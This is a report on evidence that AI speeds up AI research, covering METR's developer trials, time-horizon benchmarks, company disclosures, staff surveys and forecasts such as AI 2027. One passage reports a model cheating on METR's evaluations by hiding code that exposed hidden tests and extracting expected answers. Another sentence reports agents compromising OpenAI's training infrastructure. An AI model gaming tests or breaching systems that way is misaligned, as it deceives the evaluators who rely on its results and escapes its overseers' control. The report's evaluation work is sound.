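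The usual guess is that AI helps engineers more than scientists. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop with researchers from AI companies, government and universities, makes the same distinction. Scientists decide which experiments to run and interpret the results, while engineers write the code and keep the experiments going. Participants agreed that AI was already contributing most to engineering, especially coding. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. These anecdotes show that people use the tools heavily, but each describes a task that somebody chose because AI was good at it.

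### Trials with software developers

A controlled trial avoids that problem by assigning AI use at random. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on projects they already worked on. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and banned it for others, then compared how long the two sets took.

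In a trial that METR (2026) recounted in an update, AI made developers' tasks take 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24 per cent, while economists had predicted 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, an error of about 40 percentage points.

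The trial was small, the tools are now old, and the developers knew their projects unusually well. The trial may also have missed some tasks where AI helped most. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admitted not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI. The developer also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were hard to describe neatly, though AI might have saved more time on them.

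METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials. A speed-up below 1 means that AI slowed people down.

| | Change in time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists, 2025 | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts, 2025 | −38% | 1.61 |
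| Forecast by the developers, 2025 | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% | 0.84 |
| Measured in the second trial, original developers | −18% | 1.22 |
| Measured in the second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04 |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from no effect. The confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones. METR regards the data as very weak evidence, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.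 One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is 1.

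Other problems biased the estimate in less obvious directions. Some developers never finished tasks for which METR had banned AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that its estimate was a lower bound on their speedup.

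An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how far the speed-up would rise if the missing tasks were included. It found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent depending on the kind of task and developer, compared with about 6 per cent overall. Giving more weight to the developers and tasks that were probably missing produced about 20 per cent. The analyst deliberately chose values that favoured high speed-ups, to see how much selection could explain. But reweighting cannot recover kinds of task that nobody submitted, such as the 20-hour job in the example.

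### Time horizons and why they are getting harder to measure

Benchmarks need no volunteers willing to give up AI. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Its staff collect tasks with a clear test of success, mostly in software, and find out or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then let each model try every task, typically eight times, and fit a curve. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance that the model succeeds is

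$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model should succeed on 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly, the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of *h*. These values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading Anthropic model in early 2026.

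In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, which had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

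That report's title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that testing people on long tasks takes many hours. Having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. For an earlier version of the task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest.

Such estimates are rough. A March analysis by METR (2026) found that 80 per cent of individual people's times fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80 per cent of the estimates within a factor of four. The largest of a set of noisy numbers are likely to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look and the best models less capable. Correcting for this might lower the top horizons by about 30 per cent, although anything from no reduction to 60 per cent was possible. The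 horizons also depend on the curve fitted to the results. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and extends it further at the long end. Counting all results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record.

These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, while the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those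 tasks look too short and the growth rate wrong as well.

Equal percentage increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth of earlier years may have come from crossing this range where difficulty barely rises, and current models are well past it.

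Models have also begun to cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating attempts as failures, successes or neither. An agent that passes tests without doing the work is also of little use to a researcher who has to rely on its results.

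### Benchmarks of research engineering

Most tasks in METR's set are ordinary software work. RE-Bench, METR's smaller set of research engineering tasks, is closer to what AI researchers do. The agent gets a goal, a computer and a score to improve, like an engineer trying to make a model train faster. METR includes five of these tasks in its time-horizon suite, and in its March analysis it compared two successive Anthropic models on four of them.

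| Research-engineering task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to chat, using trial and feedback | 0% | 100% |
| Get a fixed language model to solve programming-contest problems in the Rust language | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the results of a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model whose word representations someone has scrambled | 50% | 100% |

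With one release, models went from failing most attempts at these few tasks to passing almost all of them, which had a large effect on the overall measurement. METR has published these tasks and some others, and without the public tasks Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes instead of almost 12 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and the analyst thought the scores were legitimate because the model was generally strong at optimisation. Either way, a benchmark that goes from hard to nearly solved in one release cannot be used to measure how much better the next model is.

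In June, METR found that its software tasks could no longer put an upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

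METR's November report added tasks that are not scored automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but from a much lower starting point than in coding.

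The difference probably reflects how companies train their models, since reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer at once. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had accelerated, it noted that the three measures showing acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can do this. It can't do the same for a choice of research direction, because it can take months to learn whether the choice was good. Checkable tasks also make the best benchmarks, so the easiest tests to build cover the skills that companies find easiest to train.

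### Code, computing bills and agent-workdays

AI companies could in principle observe the real work directly, and they have published more about it during 2026. The oldest kind of figure is the share of code that AI writes. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Outside the companies the share was much lower at first. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code alone wrote about 4 per cent of the changes submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

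A high share of AI-written code does not show much about how much faster the work goes. If a company's engineers write 100,000 lines a month and agents add 900,000 more because code now takes little effort to produce, AI writes 90 per cent of the code, but the engineers still write as much as before. Some of the extra lines may be valuable, and others may be for tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and engineering in August 2026 is more relevant because it refers to work instead of text, though only the company can check it.

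OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, it said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said its researchers ran agents throughout the day, often several at once, wrote code faster and ran more experiments. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, according to Fortune (2026). By November some were using up to $23,000.

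These figures mostly measure activity. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, singled out the number that is easiest to misread, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI pointed out that this number records how long agents run. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a workday, so the ratio does not mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues. The same newsletter noted that the group OpenAI calls researchers includes people in supporting roles, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide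 when to scale up.

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration* (2026), which separates research inputs, such as the use of agents relative to the cost of staff, from outputs, such as experiments and capability scores. According to Udinmwen, agents were by then completing 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. This is one of the few published success rates for tasks that researchers needed done, as opposed to benchmark tasks, which are designed to be scored.

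### What people say about their own speed-up

Companies have also surveyed their staff. Anthropic's published surveys of researchers and engineers were small, with fewer than 20 people for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and about 130 in a Slack poll for a later model, Mythos. METR suspects that respondents to such surveys give high numbers because they estimate how long everything they did with AI would have taken by hand, including work they would not have done without AI.

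METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they produced with it (value). The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

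A hypothetical week shows how two different estimates of AI's speed-up can both be correct. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours on experiments that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and 4 hours on data dashboards that would have taken 40. All of this work would have taken 85 hours without AI, so the researcher worked about 2.1 times as fast. But if the dashboards are only as valuable as 3 hours of experiments done without AI, the researcher produced 48 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, which is a speed-up of only 1.2 times. The second number is a better guide to the pace of AI research, although it is harder to estimate.

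METR doubted even the answers about value. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were far from a random sample. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of salary for a month's access to AI, which is consistent with a large benefit, but METR put little weight on hypothetical payments.

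Looking back, survey respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial, who were working at that time, gave nearly the same estimate of their speed-up afterwards, but the trial measured a factor of 0.84, which is a slowdown. The two groups differ, and one estimated value while the other estimated speed, so it would be wrong to apply the same correction to the factor of 2 that respondents reported for 2026. Still, both groups were confident that AI helped by a similar amount when the only controlled measurement found no benefit.

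### An outside look at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the speed of AI research at the company as a whole, rather than timing people at work. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. Over eleven weeks, a small team reviewed unpublished data on models, computing, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

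METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

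METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain. On the central estimate, progress was running at 1.9 times its old rate, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed to the first burst in late 2025. The index also consists mostly of well-defined tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

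Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help rival developers. METR disclosed the removals and listed the kinds of evidence affected. It added that much of the removed material was open to several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

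Anthropic also described its research speedup differently to different audiences. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean well below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning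 threshold for automated research.

Toner and colleagues warned in January that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The releases have improved, but companies still choose what to release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. The bias could go either way, since a company may want to advertise fast progress when raising money and play it down when facing regulation.

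### Where the measures disagree

The designs differ in what they can establish, and most of them err in a predictable direction.

| Design | Recent result | What it can show | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial (METR, from August 2025) | Speed-up of 1.04 to 1.22 | The effect of AI on the tasks that developers submit | Too low, because the most helpful uses go missing |
| Benchmark (METR, November 2026) | 50 per cent success at up to 27 hours | What an agent can do alone when software can check the result | Too high for ordinary research |
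| Company records (OpenAI, November 2026) | 46 per cent success on tasks of two to four hours | How agents do on real requests | Unclear, because the company selects and classifies the data |
| Survey (METR, early 2026) | 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value | What workers believe | Too high, judging by 2025 |
| Capability trend (METR at Anthropic, October 2026) | Progress 1.9 times as fast | The pace of the whole process, whatever the cause | Could be either |

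The widest gap is between benchmarks and company records. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two using time horizons at 80 per cent success. The METR-style horizon he estimated from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured for the same models on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models in September, he derived a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

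An 80 per cent horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with agents completing nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. In METR's formula, a time horizon of 2 hours and the slope used earlier, 0.6, give a success rate of 44 per cent on a three-hour task and an 80 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes. Success on real research work at OpenAI therefore seems to decline with task length as gradually as it does on METR's benchmark, but the time horizon is near 2 hours, compared with up to 27 hours on the benchmark.

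Some of the gap arises because people who time themselves on METR's tasks are usually new to them, whereas a company's researchers already know their code, so the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. Researchers may also give agents vague or impossible requests, which no benchmark would include. Naam acknowledges that the index he converted may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. He could not test the second possibility because Anthropic has not published comparable records. But the choice of index alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. Most of the gap probably arises because benchmarks leave out work whose goals somebody still has to define and whose results somebody still has to judge.

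Estimates of speed-ups differ less than estimates of horizons do. An agent that fails at a long task can still save hours if a person corrects it halfway, so a company whose agents have a two-hour horizon may see a large gain. A twofold rise in Anthropic's pace of progress is also consistent with a small effect in METR's second trial, which tested older tools on ordinary open-source projects. The two estimates are about a year apart, and measured horizons grow tenfold in that time. Nobody has a controlled measurement from inside an AI company with current models.

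Such measurements are also getting harder to make. METR has considered assigning whole developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from holding back their best tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect. METR has also considered shorter, better-paid experiments, and proposed taking AI away from some volunteers for a month. Each design needs some work done without AI, which one developer in the second trial compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The greater the speed-up from AI, the longer this work takes relative to working with AI. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to 2 hours, someone still has to spend the full 20 for comparison.

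## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated, and how the early ones have fared

Published forecasts of when AI research will be automated range from 2027 to 2140. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but much of the spread comes from differences in the questions they answered. AI may be able to write a publishable paper decades before it can do a researcher's whole job. Most of the forecast dates are still in the future, but the same people also made shorter-range predictions, and enough of those can now be checked to show in which direction different forecasters tend to err.

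### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey began in 2016 with responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked most of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points pairing a year with a probability, such as the years by which they saw a 10 per cent and a 50 per cent chance. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50 per cent in 2061.

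A smaller group instead estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their average forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2138. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet this date was 77 years later than the date for tasks.

Respondents who had studied in Europe expected AI researcher, one of the example occupations, to be fully automatable by 2096, while those who had studied in Asia expected this by 2125 and those who had studied in North America by 2140. They expected surgeons' work to be fully automatable 34 to 83 years earlier. If the answers about tasks were right, machines would be able to do AI research by 2061 at the latest, so the survey's dates for automating its respondents' own job differ by up to 79 years.

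*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey in the series, collected 2,778 responses in October 2023.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

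The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations has lasted through all three rounds. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations but could not choose between them. Respondents may have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility. They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The two questions were also set up differently. The one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the one about occupations had them think through particular jobs first.

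Other changes in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought success had a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of success by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

The forecast date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the averaged curve rises so slowly that a modest change in belief moves the date a long way. A straight line between the two points from the 2022 survey gives about a one-third chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and a year later the chance was a half. On the 32 narrower milestones that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in 2019 and also found a date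 of 2060, so expert opinion had barely moved for six years before ChatGPT.

In 2023 respondents also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be fully automatable. They most often chose computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77. Computer and mathematical occupations now have the highest observed use of AI. Respondents could still be right, because heavy use is not full automation, but they may have judged the difficulty of their own work differently from that of other people's work.

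### The survey milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey included 32 narrower milestones, and for each one a few dozen respondents forecast when it would be reached. Not all of them have clear outcomes. The table lists seven whose forecasts can be compared with what happened.

| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
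| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2022 | A program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 but not the very best |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Respondents in 2023 still expected it in the future |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Reached by 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
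| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Probably reached by 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely reached by 2026 |

The forecasts for games were about right, and the forecast for laundry was too early. The coding and essay forecasts were about three years too late, which is good for predictions made before large language models existed. The mathematics forecasts were wrong by decades. The 2025 date for the Putnam is an inference from a similar contest. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. People can still argue about whether AI systems do the last milestone's task "routinely", but the systems have now settled questions that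 mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

The 2023 respondents made the same mistake about mathematics, even though they had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. They expected AI to produce publishable theorems by 2045 and to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey question required the machine to work without further human input, so there may be some dispute about whether this proof counts, but that requirement hardly explains a 24-year gap.

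Three of the 2023 milestones concern AI research directly. Respondents gave AI an even chance of being able, by 2028, to download an open language model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark, given only a one-sentence instruction. METR's tests suggest that AI reached this milestone about two years early, because by early 2026 the best model passed every attempt at a harder version, training a small model to chat by trial and feedback. The survey dates for the other two are 2035 for replicating a published machine-learning study and 2042 for carrying out a new study and writing it up to the standard of a leading conference. AI would have to do each of these without human help, which is currently the hard part.

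Some survey forecasts can never be scored. In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences what share of all paid human tasks machines could already do (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The median answer was 21.5 per cent, and respondents expected 40 per cent within five years and 60 per cent within ten. The first deadline passed in 2023, but the 21.5 per cent wasn't based on a list of tasks, so no one can repeat the count to see whether the share reached 40 per cent.

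### Interviews and panels

Interviews give more of the reasoning behind forecasts than surveys do. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for about an hour each about their work and how AI might change it over the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might take over half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate little. The other two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound.

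All eight participants expected AI to take over coding and debugging before it could come up with hypotheses or interpret results, partly because engineering fills most of the working day and errors in it are easier to spot. Choosing what to work on takes little time but largely determines whether a project is worthwhile, and they thought it required a kind of novelty and deep reasoning that AI lacked. One participant doubted that automating the code would help much even if it worked, because writing it yourself teaches you what to suspect when an experiment goes wrong.

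Two years later, the predicted order has held up. Agents at OpenAI help most with coding and troubleshooting, while OpenAI reports that high-level planning remains a minimal share of their output. The two optimists look closest on speed so far. OpenAI's researchers already hand experiments to agents in plain language, although people often have to step in. The "extremely optimistic" gain of 20 to 50 per cent is around the bottom of what METR's 2026 survey respondents reported for the value of their work, but above what METR's controlled trial measured, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

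Six of the eight researchers Owen interviewed also said that AI able to solve two sample problems, one in modifying a model's code and one in debugging, would significantly speed up AI research. Models now succeed on nearly all attempts at some comparable tests from METR, and the speedup seems real but smaller than "automating AI research" suggests. It is unclear whether the six were right, because "significantly" is too vague.

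Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers a year later, in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles pieces of research while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole cycle. "We first get a model that's really good at coding," one said, and superhuman research would follow with a little more work. Researchers at the leading companies mostly accepted the last step, while academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The sample was not neutral, since 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part and the team found some of the interviewees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement.

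In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in forecasting contests rather than their knowledge of AI. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. AI research is one of those occupations, so the forecasts give only the latest date by which AI would outperform AI researchers. A respondent could expect AI to do AI research in 2030 and still answer 2047 if they expected some other desk job to take that long.

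### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known early date comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. Its first big milestone is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding job at a leading AI company as well as the best engineer there, but faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, this coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher follows a few months later, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

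The forecasters dated the first step, a superhuman coder, by extrapolating the growth of METR's time horizon to the point where AI could handle very long coding tasks, then adding time for the gap between benchmark tasks and real engineering. For the later steps, they estimated how long people alone would need and divided by the speed-up from the AI already available. For example, if people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and the coder makes research five times as fast, the step takes about ten months. Each step raises the speed-up for the next, so the later dates fall close together, and any error in the first date shifts all the others.

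Some contributors expected later dates than the scenario gave. AI Futures, the group behind it, has since said that Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. Lifland had added time for unknown mistakes in the model and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

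In December 2025 the group published a new model with a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029. Three months later, according to AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median had moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A shift of well over a year in three months is a fair response to new evidence, but it is also a reason for caution about the current date.

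By the summer of 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. AI Futures now gives most weight to the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. Its simplest version takes the part of the speed-up above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If the speed-up is *u* now, doubles in this sense every *d* months, and must reach *U*, the wait in months is

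$$t = d \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target speed-up of 20. With these, the formula gives a wait of about 21 months from August 2026. Each of the other rows below changes one of his estimates.

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
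| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Raising the target speed-up from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. In forecasts based on time horizons, the choice of target can change the answer enormously. The doubling time matters much more than the target here, and the evidence for it is thin. The shorter estimates of it rest on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise may come from comparing unlike groups. METR also suspects that people overstate such numbers. After an adjustment, the survey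 results imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because other researchers had the impression that the speed-up is growing more slowly.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. But the methods share an underlying model of how AI capabilities grow, and the same few people chose the inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple speed-up formula before choosing his own inputs. A third forecaster at the group, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's forecast was too confident and cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

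AI Futures has also graded the original scenario, and estimates that progress across its chosen measures is running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. A pace of 75 per cent means that progress predicted to take 12 months took 16. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent it would arrive in early 2028.

For a detailed scenario, that is a good score so far, though the forecasters chose the measures and graded themselves. But the estimated speed-up of AI companies' own software research, an important measure for this report, has lagged well behind the others, partly because the group now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. The scenario also expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened, and it overestimated public attention to AI.

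Later dates will be harder to grade. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure after agents compromised it, and later paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. If 2028 passes without an Automated Coder, forecasters and critics could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its no-slowdown condition wasn't met.

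### Company targets and executives' statements

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported a second target of a "fully automated" researcher by 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target. The claim is credible under OpenAI's definition, which required only a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long. Some teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. By August one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000 of computing a day on agents.

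The definition is also easy to satisfy because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. An agent that finishes a two-day task one time in five, with a person correcting it twice, can "carry out" the task in some sense. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI used another AI system to judge success, people often stepped in on the longer tasks, and in November agents still finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

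OpenAI met its target on time by its own standard. It has not shown that it would have met a stricter one, such as finishing most two- or three-day tasks without help. OpenAI's target was an "intern", though, and human interns need supervision too.

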